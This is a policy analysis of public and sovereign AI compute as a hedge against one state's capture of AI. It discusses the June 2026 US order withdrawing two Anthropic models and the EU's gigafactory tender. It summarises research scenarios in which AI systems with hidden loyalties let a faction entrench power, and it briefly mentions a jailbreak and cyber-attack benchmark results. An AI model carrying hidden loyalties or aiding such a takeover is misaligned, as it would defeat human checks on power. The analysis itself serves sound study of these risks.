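# Sovereign and multinational public compute as insurance against one state's control of AI

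## What capture means and what reserve compute would have to do

Public compute is AI computing capacity that governments own, fund or buy for public purposes. Universities, start-ups and ministries use it, mostly because renting the same capacity from a commercial cloud company costs too much. Lately governments have also wanted it because they depend on the United States and China for AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that these two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, concludes that no country, including these two, can claim complete self-sufficiency.

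Governments have responded with plans for national and shared computing capacity outside the leading American and Chinese firms. Many of them govern middle powers, which are states with substantial economies or AI expertise but no leading AI developer, such as Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the EU's members. They often call this capacity sovereign compute, meaning that a state claims to control it. That claim needs checking in each case, because a state may own the building while a foreign company runs the machines, or run the machines itself but depend on a single foreign company to replace the chips.

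Supporters sometimes present public compute as insurance. This is easy to believe for high cloud prices but harder to believe for capture, which means lasting control of frontier AI by one state, or by a ruler, faction or firm within it, that others cannot check or undo. To protect people against capture, a reserve would have to keep working after the strongest AI developer, or the government above it, had become the adversary.

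### Training, inference and the cluster

An accelerator is a processor specialised for AI, such as an Nvidia GPU. To train a model, thousands of accelerators process a huge body of text, images and code, and after every batch they adjust the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned) so that its predictions improve a little. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

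During training, accelerators must constantly share their adjustments to the model, so they usually sit on one very fast network, with enough power and cooling to run them all at once for weeks or months. Inference requests from different users are independent, so an operator can spread them over many smaller sites. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 accelerators for serving Kimi K3, a very large model whose weights anyone may download. Woodward and Rogoyski put the working unit of frontier computing in 2026 at a cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

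Hardware suited to training is also less widespread. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found accelerators in 132 of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. Those 132 regions were spread over 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure for training. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) repeats researchers' labels for this pattern: a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly deploy it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. The count includes hardware located in a country regardless of who owns it, and a country can have some training hardware but far too little to train a leading model.

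A customer that loses a contract for a model can often sign with another vendor and redirect its software, which may be painful but doesn't require building anything. A lost training cluster is harder to replace. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that nobody can move computing capacity freely, because power, cooling, network delay and reliability all tie it to a place. Power and cooling equipment takes years to arrive, and the replacement chips would probably come from the same manufacturer as the lost ones. A government that wants a training reserve therefore has to build it before the emergency, whereas it can arrange a second model supplier fairly late.

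### Three dangers

The most familiar danger is that a firm dominates its market. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Nvidia had 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Customers of such firms may pay too much and accept bad terms, but they can still turn to competition law and rival suppliers, and they have time to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment must explain why the available means of correction would fail.

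A cut-off is a government's or supplier's withdrawal of models, chips or services from users abroad. In June 2026, for example, the American developer Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide after a US order. The fear of cut-offs is older than AI. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances from the state in control are never fully credible. A cut-off can do great harm even if it ends in a few weeks. It could also serve as a tool of capture, but a state can cut off foreigners without anyone inside it having seized anything.

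In the third case, a ruler or faction uses AI to make its hold on power permanent. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for this, all of which must hold: AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses it to disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A monopoly may meet only the first condition.

The argument that AI could let a ruler entrench their power rests on the ruler no longer needing other people's cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems loyal to one person could do those jobs, strikes would stop nothing, and the leader could replace even the allies who helped in the coup. Forethought adds that such a leader might stay in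 power indefinitely, and that a coup in the country at the frontier might extend to the rest of the world if AI had given that country extreme dominance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a related route, in which a country or company at the frontier turns a temporary lead into permanent dominance by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited. Military force may not be necessary. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, in an interview introduced by Qureshi, suggests that people with vast AI workforces might get round checks and balances that evolved to work at human speed.

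The systems discussed here do not yet exist in the form these scenarios require. Forethought says that the risk depends on AI much more advanced than that of 2025 and, for the loyal workforce, on its use in armies and governments. It also thinks that early countermeasures could make the risk very low. The design of a reserve, though, depends on who the adversary would be, and that is probably someone with authority over the companies that make the chips and run the clouds.

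A hypothetical case shows the difference. A country of ten million people builds a hall with 20,000 accelerators. The government owns the hall, but a cloud company from the leading AI state operates it, and the machines need regular software licences from a manufacturer in that same state. In the third year, the biggest model vendor triples its prices. The government loads an open-weight model in the hall and moves its ministries over, which ends the vendor's leverage. In the sixth year, a faction takes lasting control of the leading state and its AI developers, and bans foreign governments from running advanced AI without its permission. It enforces the ban by ordering the cloud company to stop work and the manufacturer to stop renewing licences. The hall shuts down in the same week as the commercial services it was meant to replace.

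### The insurance comparison

Anyone buying insurance needs to know which losses it covers, because the exclusions can be large. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, requires standalone cyber policies starting on or after 31 March 2023 to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's security or its ability to function, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. A company with good cyber cover can therefore have no claim after the worst attack. A compute plan may contain a similar exclusion that nobody wrote down. The hall in the invented case protected against price rises but not against orders from the operator's home government.

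An insurance payout in money is little use to a ministry that cannot buy AI services at any price, so a compute reserve provides hours of machine time instead. Delivering those hours depends on the operator, the chip manufacturer that supplies parts and software, and the government on whose land the machines stand, and any of them can fail to do its part.

Insurers can fail in the same event as the people they insure. Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992 and made several insurance companies insolvent (Kinghorn (2017) counts 11; AXA XL's *Remembering Hurricane Andrew's lessons, 30 years later*, citing an industry institute, counts at least 16). Their risks were too concentrated. *Insurers' Ability to Pay Catastrophe Claims*, by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reports one study in which a $20 billion Florida hurricane bankrupted a number of insurers even though the industry as a whole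 had the resources to cover its catastrophe risk. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) warns that small, reasonable accounts can add up to a peak exposure that nobody modelled. Twenty governments would face a similar risk if each bought a sensible number of accelerators from the same manufacturer, under the same country's export law.

Bankers call this wrong-way risk. *Wrong way risk*, an explanation published by Risk.net, describes it as a situation in which the other party becomes more likely to default as the amount it owes you rises. The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019), part of the international rules for banks, distinguishes two forms. General wrong-way risk arises when default becomes more likely as broad market conditions worsen. The compute version would be a trade war that increases every state's need for a reserve while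 cutting every reserve's supply of chips. Specific wrong-way risk comes from the nature of the transaction, as when a reserve meant to protect against a foreign state is run by a company that must obey that state.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Write C for capture and F for the failure of the reserve. The chance of both is

P(C and F) = P(C) × P(F given C).

Suppose, for illustration, that capture has a 2 per cent chance of happening over some period and that the reserve has a 5 per cent chance of being out of action at any given moment. If the two are unrelated, the chance of needing the reserve and not having it is 0.02 × 0.05, or one in a thousand. If capture always disables the reserve, the chance is one in fifty, twenty times higher. In general, it is the probability of capture multiplied by the probability that the reserve fails given capture. The buyer needs to know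 that second probability, but an operator's reliability record in ordinary years only gives an estimate of how often the reserve fails overall, and there is no record of how often it fails under capture.

The comparison with insurance fails in one respect, because nobody can calculate a fair premium for cover against capture. An insurer sets premiums from many past losses and spreads those losses over many customers, but capture has no claims history and would hit every policyholder at once. One can still examine how a particular reserve might fail to deliver the promised compute.

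### Five tests

*Scale.* The facility needs frontier scale, meaning enough computing power to train a model comparable with the best ones when it opens, rather than when ministers approved the plan. Woodward and Rogoyski say the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At that rate, a budget that matched the frontier on approval would cover between an eighth and roughly a fortieth of the cost three years later. The capacity must also be available to one project, because a large machine that four hundred research groups share may never train a large model.

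One test of reserve compute is whether another state can lawfully stop it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains the two main legal routes. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its soil. Under the nationality principle, it also has jurisdiction over its own companies abroad, which gives it a legal claim over the foreign data centres they operate. The paper catalogues 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of them, but 48 per cent by investment value, and 56 per cent by value among projects with reported AI uses. These figures are a first estimate, because the data end in 2024, include planned projects, and name no operator for about half of the entries. A legal claim is also weaker than control, since a government must still be able to enforce it. Commercial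 "sovereign" packages do not settle the question. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, surveyed those offered by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI and found that they can increase domestic control but often rearrange dependencies.

*Host takeover.* Can the host government seize or misuse the site? Building at home under a domestic operator is the obvious way to pass the foreign-orders test, but it makes this test harder to pass because the host can use both its laws and its police. Partners in a shared project must ask whether they could enforce their treaty rights over machines in another country. In a national project, the nation's own future rulers might use a large cluster under direct executive command as an instrument of capture. Forethought advises governments to "coup-proof" any plan for a single centralised AI project, and to avoid centralisation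 unless other risks make it necessary. Evidence in a facility's favour would include a second site in another country, copies of the weights held by several parties, and access keys that no one government holds alone.

*Resupply.* How long could the reserve run without new chips, parts and software? Singh and Sengupta (2025) note in *Sovereign AI* that American firms design most advanced AI chips and that factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, so almost any reserve would depend on those suppliers from the start. They also point out that models need continuing updates and monitoring, which can gradually make a system that began under national control dependent on other countries. A facility can run longer if it has spare parts, repair skills and software that local engineers can maintain. But even a perfectly maintained facility will fall behind if the frontier keeps advancing.

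A reserve needs *access* rules, agreed before a crisis, that set who may use it and who decides. A committee can weigh research proposals in a quiet year, but in a crisis hospitals, the armed forces, cyber-defence agencies and partner governments would all ask for the same machines at once. Without agreed rules, whoever controls the building will decide. Access also matters for capture, because a reserve that only the head of government may use could be safe from every foreign order and still give no protection to the people under that government.

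Not every danger requires reserve compute to pass every test. Modest inference capacity and fair access may be enough against a dominant firm. To withstand a cut-off lasting some months, the reserve would also need protection from foreign orders and a stock of spare parts. Capture is by far the most demanding case, because nobody would know when the emergency would end.

### What a reserve that cannot train is worth

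Most states will never own a frontier training cluster, but a smaller reserve can still be useful. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) claims no more for a modest shared reserve than that it makes dependence reversible. If outside access is withdrawn, a group of states that can move its critical work onto its own machines and keep it running there can withstand the loss and bargain over the terms for restoring access, while a state with no fallback has to accept whatever terms it is offered.

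Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that machines under domestic control, serving open-weight or licensed models to government and critical infrastructure, would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The machines and the model weights are useless without each other, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights locally in advance. A download site can close as readily as a commercial service. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

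The stored model would be weaker than the best closed models, judging by tests of Kimi K3 that British and American government evaluators ran that same month. On a simulated corporate network that an attacker crosses in 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times in ten. On a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models averaged twenty. Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity", and the gap matters for anyone defending against attackers with better models. But much defensive work, such as sorting logs, ranking patches and reviewing code, does not need a frontier model.

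By one estimate, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so the owners of a fixed set of machines can train or adapt better models over time. This assumes that they have access to the new methods, which they might not after a capture.

Capture also weakens the bargaining argument, since a ruler whom nobody can check has little reason to bargain. The reserve would still let hospitals, tax offices and armed forces refuse the captor's newer models and run older ones under local control. This matters because, as Forethought argues, developers could build AI systems with hidden loyalties that are very hard to detect. Refusing would be most useful early on, while courts, officials or rival companies inside the leading state could still undo the capture.

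## The June 2026 order that withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two new American AI models, and the company that made them switched them off for everyone in response. Nobody seized power, and officials lifted the order within three weeks. It is still the closest other governments have come to learning what they would lose, and how fast, if the leading AI state withheld its best models from other countries.

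### From launch to recall and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like preparation for an attack.

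Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times reprinted its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Under US rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered a bank in Paris, a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. France 24's *At the mercy of Silicon Valley?* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

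The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled them for all customers that night and left its older models running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and it thought a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

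Lutnick made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, yet British users needed a licence like everyone else. The exemptions he granted on 26 June went to American organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, agencies and other institutions regained access to Mythos 5, as did their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of Mythos 5 had by then weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

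The Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The availability of Mythos 5 abroad was less clear, because on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for Glasswing's international partners.

Commerce lifted the licence requirement on the condition that Anthropic keep its promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. Foreign customers therefore regained access under a deal between Washington and one company, and Commerce could withdraw that access again.

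### How a letter could stop a running model

Export controls usually work through public rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them, publishes which goods and technologies need a licence for which destinations. The bureau can also send a single company a private letter, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, saying that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally requires.

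According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. No earlier letter was as broad as this one, which covered every foreign national. The earlier letters matter for public compute because they show that Commerce can restrict chip sales with the same kind of letter. A manufacturer that supplies accelerators to a European or Canadian facility could receive one, and the government that paid for the facility might learn of it only when a delivery failed to arrive.

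*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the international law firm Mayer Brown, explains the two powers that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that, given the models' reported offensive abilities, the worry about foreign intelligence services had some basis in fact. But it finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

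It was also unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had been exporting. When someone in Lyon uses Fable 5, their prompt goes to a data centre and the model's reply comes back, but the weights never move. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers what the government might lawfully control in that exchange. The weights are the easiest candidate, since they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would hardly affect ordinary users. It would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people who might repair the safeguards.

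Another candidate is the model's output. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But that argument applies only to dangerous answers, and the order also stopped Fable 5 from translating a contract or tidying a spreadsheet. He says that to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to prevent dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were strong enough.

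The bureau's record made the theory harder to defend. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of cloud software as not an export, as long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

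To cover foreigners inside the United States, Commerce needed a different doctrine, the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a chatbot involves such a release, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. Commerce might answer that access leaks the technology slowly through distillation, in which a rival developer sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that computers run. A determined engineer can partly do this, but the regulations do not treat handing over that version as a deemed export.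 Because distillation requires so many queries, it also seems a better argument for limiting heavy users than for cutting off a hospital.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike the order down, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory powers. These objections are serious, but they did not help foreign users in the meantime. Anthropic obeyed within hours, while saying publicly that the government was wrong. A disputed legal claim was enough to stop the service because Anthropic is an American company and its managers faced criminal penalties.

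### The rule that Washington had dropped

In January 2025, the Biden administration had issued a much more systematic set of controls than the June 2026 order, the AI Diffusion Rule. It put the weights of advanced models on the control list and capped AI chip exports according to the tier it assigned to the buyer's country. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, saying it would have stifled American innovation.

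The older rule's controls on models were narrower than those in Lutnick's letter. They covered weights but not the use of a model over the internet, so they would not have affected a ministry in Warsaw that paid to query an American model. The letter cut off that access but did not restrict the chip trade. The older rule was still the greater worry for anyone planning public compute, because a cap on accelerators limits how large a national facility can grow. Foreign governments could at least read that rule and see what their countries were allowed to buy, whereas nobody outside Anthropic and the US government could read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

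Dropping the rule gave foreign buyers little security. Commerce kept its statutory authority and its power to restrict individual companies by letter, and it used them on a technology that had faced no export restrictions the day before. A government that signs a twenty-year lease on a data centre depends on export decisions made throughout the lease as well as the rules in force when it signs.

### Europe's response

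The order overshadowed the G7 leaders' talks on AI in Evian, France, the following week, according to an Associated Press report (Newsday, 2026). French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American officials' recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but he called the reaction "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI firms might lose value if they could switch off access like a light. He said France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down.

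Macron also sought a quicker remedy. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he discussed with the other leaders and with AI executives how "trusted partners" abroad might receive the most advanced models. Such access could have helped European cyber-defenders within weeks, whereas a domestic industry takes years to build, but Washington would still have decided who counted as trusted. A government could sensibly pursue both remedies, using access to meet its immediate needs and a domestic industry to reduce its dependence on Washington.

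The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, went further in a note published on 15 June, *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It calls the order the arrival of a long-feared "kill switch" and groups it with earlier cutoffs. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has lost access to American digital services since the United States sanctioned him in 2025. The council doubts that a large or long-lasting shutdown of ordinary office software or cloud hosting is likely, but it regards frontier models as different because Washington now treats them as strategic assets.

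The council argues that housing machines and data in France might give the French some leverage in negotiations, but would not stop the United States from switching off an American service that runs on them. The council is right about this, because a French server would have kept Fable 5 available in June only if someone other than Anthropic had held the weights and been willing to defy the order. The council also worries that American technology companies will take most of the capacity in the data centres now being built in France, and it wants European governments to reserve part of the publicly funded machines for research on frontier models. The June episode does not show whether those machines are large enough for that research.

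The European Commission's action plan of 7 July on cybersecurity and AI took a similar view of Europe's position. It acknowledged that developers outside the EU build most frontier systems, and that opaque processes often determine who can use them (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*). Brookings, a research institute in Washington, judged that the order had fuelled demands for "AI sovereignty" that were already growing in many countries.

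William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the US Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers and push other countries to develop their own products. He says this happened with night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption, among other products. The substitutes may be inferior at first, but buyers prefer them to nothing. Reinsch also opposes loose controls, and thinks that mass exports of American AI would leak to China and Russia. His examples give some reason to think that a cut-off can create the political will for public compute. They are weaker evidence that the compute would be any good, since training a frontier model costs far more than copying night-vision goggles.

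### The security case for the order

The administration's defenders present the order as a response to a security flaw rather than an attempt to cut off allies. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that could make a cyber weapon usable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The White House called the controls a last resort, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations.

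Several facts fit this account. The order covered two models, and foreigners could still use Anthropic's older models and all of its competitors' models. It did not single out any region, so Europeans were in the same position as Indians, Brazilians and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The government lifted the order soon after Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Officials who wanted to deny allies the technology permanently would probably not have accepted a software fix.

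It is unclear whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that several weaker ones, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order barely hindered attackers, who could have used another model, and considerably hindered defenders. Over a hundred security researchers objected publicly that the ban was obstructing legitimate work.

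Some also suspect that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. But the government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor, to limit the release of its next models, though it did not order it to. On 26 June OpenAI released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The public evidence does not show how much security concerns drove the original decision and how much the feud did.

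For a ministry in Madrid or Seoul, the risk is much the same whether the motive was security or the feud. If it was security, Washington withdrew a service from its allies because of a flaw they had not caused and could not inspect. If it was the feud, they lost the service over a quarrel that did not involve them. Foreign users were bystanders in either case, which is somewhat reassuring about American intentions but does little to make American models safer to rely on.

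### A cut-off with the checks still working

Very few people had to agree to withdraw the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reports. A faction that took lasting control of the US government would inherit this power and could use it without passing a law or sending anyone to a data centre. Users abroad might again first learn of a withdrawal from an error message.

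People could still contest the decision, though. Anthropic criticised the order on the day it arrived. The press had the text within four days, a customer was in court within eleven, and members of Congress questioned the responsible official. Foreign leaders could lobby both the president and the company. These checks may not have caused the reversal, which came out of direct talks between Anthropic and the government, but under capture none of them could work. The June order is therefore not evidence that anyone in Washington was attempting capture, or a sign that it is close.

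Planners can learn more from the order about how a reserve might fail than about how likely they are to need one. A state whose emergency plan was to run an American company's newest model, even in its own building, would have lost that model within hours. A state with its own machines and a stored open-weight model could have carried on, but so could anyone who switched to an older commercial model that week, as most users presumably did. Allies could not replace Mythos 5's ability to find vulnerabilities before attackers did. The order did not test the rest of a reserve. The United States stopped no chip deliveries, revoked no software licences and told no cloud company to close a foreign site, so nobody learned how long a national facility would keep running after such measures.

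## The EU's AI factories and gigafactories

The European Union was planning its own large AI facilities well before the June order. In February 2025 it announced plans for "AI gigafactories", data centres big enough to train advanced models on European soil, and in July 2026 it invited companies to bid to build up to seven. None exists yet, but the EU has published the law, the tender documents and an outline of the contracts. These show who would own the machines, who could use them, and how much the sites would still depend on American companies.

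### From supercomputers to gigafactories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body in Luxembourg, runs the AI factories programme. It buys supercomputers with money from the EU budget and national governments. In December 2024 it chose the first seven "AI factories", each of which combines a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help start-ups and researchers use it. Six more followed in March 2025, funded by about €485 million of EU and national money, according to Evertiq's *Second wave of AI factories set to drive EU-wide innovation* (2025). By June 2026 the network had 19 factories in 16 countries. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a presentation for prospective bidders, puts the total investment at €2.6 billion, an average of less than €140 million per factory.

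That sum buys a good research machine but nothing close to a frontier training cluster. EU governments acknowledged in the preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the law behind the gigafactories, that even the most advanced factories would develop mainly mid-range models and that the next generation of frontier models would need much larger sites.

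Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the gigafactories at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, an initiative to raise up to €200 billion of European investment in AI. Some supporters called them a "CERN for AI", a name others use for quite different proposals. When the Commission asked informally who might want to build one, it received 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, though other reports give 76. The possible sites were in at least ten countries, from Portugal to Finland.

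EuroHPC had no legal power to support facilities of this kind, so the Commission proposed amending its founding regulation in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, dates the new law's adoption to 16 January 2026. The formal tender opened on 30 July, seven weeks after the US order. The order may have made the plan more popular, but the EU already had the plan before the order was issued.

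### How large a gigafactory must be

The regulation requires a gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many of the most advanced AI processors as Europe's strongest AI factories have now. The machine used for comparison is JUPITER, in Germany. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) rates JUPITER at about 24,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit based on the H100, an Nvidia accelerator. Three times JUPITER is 72,000 and four times is 96,000, and EuroHPC rounded these up to minimums of 75,000 and 100,000. The figure of 100,000 chips that often appears in news reports is the minimum for only the larger of two classes of gigafactory, and it applies only after a second phase of building.

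| | Medium-scale (Lot 1) | Large-scale (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum size, first phase (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size, second phase (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for computing, second phase | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

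If EuroHPC filled all seven places at the minimum size, the gigafactories would have 220,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase and 600,000 in the second. Quartz (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the gigafactories and AI factories together would more than double the EU's present AI computing capacity. But the 600,000 would be spread across at least seven sites under separate operators, so one developer could not simply borrow them all for a single training run.

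An H100-equivalent is also not a chip. EuroHPC wants bidders to install the newest accelerators, most of which are faster than the H100, so a gigafactory could reach 100,000 with far fewer processors. EuroHPC is publishing a list of scores for common accelerators and has a formula for the rest. It rests on the fact that chips work faster when they store each number in fewer binary digits, or bits, at some cost in precision. For each number format p, the formula combines the chip's sustained speed C with its memory bandwidth B:

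P(p) = 1 / [ 1 / (I(p) × B / f) + 1 / C(p) ]

I(p) is the number of operations per byte fetched from memory, which EuroHPC sets at values from 0.125 for 32-bit numbers to 1 for 4-bit numbers. The constant f is 0.001. The chip's score is a weighted average of its results, with 5 per cent of the weight on 32-bit formats, 35 per cent on 16-bit, 37.5 per cent on 8-bit and 22.5 per cent on 4-bit. The H100 scores 501.08, and EuroHPC divides every other chip's score by that number.

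The weights matter because the H100 has no native 4-bit arithmetic and scores zero for it. A newer chip might have twice the H100's speed and bandwidth, and also run one 4-bit format at twice its own 8-bit speed. Based on the H100's published specifications, the formula would count this chip as about 2.8 H100s. A site could then reach 100,000 H100-equivalents with some 35,500 chips, which in the 8-bit and 16-bit formats would be only as fast as about 71,000 H100s. Developers have so far used 4-bit numbers mostly for inference and the longer formats for training, so the official count may overstate a gigafactory's capacity to train models.

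Bidders may build sites of any size, and larger sites score better, but the EU's maximum contribution stays the same. Even by the official count, a large gigafactory of the minimum size would not match a 2026 frontier cluster of 100,000 accelerators until some years later.

### Who pays, and when

Private consortia would build the gigafactories, and governments would be customers. A consortium may bring together cloud companies, chip suppliers, telecoms firms, banks and public bodies. EuroHPC expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. Through EuroHPC, the EU and the participating governments would sign long contracts for computing time, which the operator could show to its lenders as guaranteed income. Eighteen member states, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform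 (2026), an EU website.

The regulation limits the EU's share to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, which includes chips, storage, networking, cooling for the machines and essential software. One or more governments must contribute at least as much as the EU. Before the launch, EuroHPC JU issued guidance that applied the same limit to the national share, so public funding would cover at most about a third of the equipment cost. The consortium pays for the building and the running costs.

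Four medium-scale projects at €500 million each and three large ones at €1 billion each would cost the EU €5 billion. National governments would add €5 billion, and EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) predicts more than €20 billion from private investors. The private figure follows almost directly from the cap. If €10 billion is 34 per cent of the equipment cost, the total is about €29 billion, and investors have to cover the remaining €19 billion as well as the buildings.

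The €10 billion is a ceiling that projects may not reach. To receive the full €1 billion from the EU, a large gigafactory would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment alone, which is more than EuroHPC's rough estimate for an entire site. A project that spent €4 billion on equipment could get at most €680 million.

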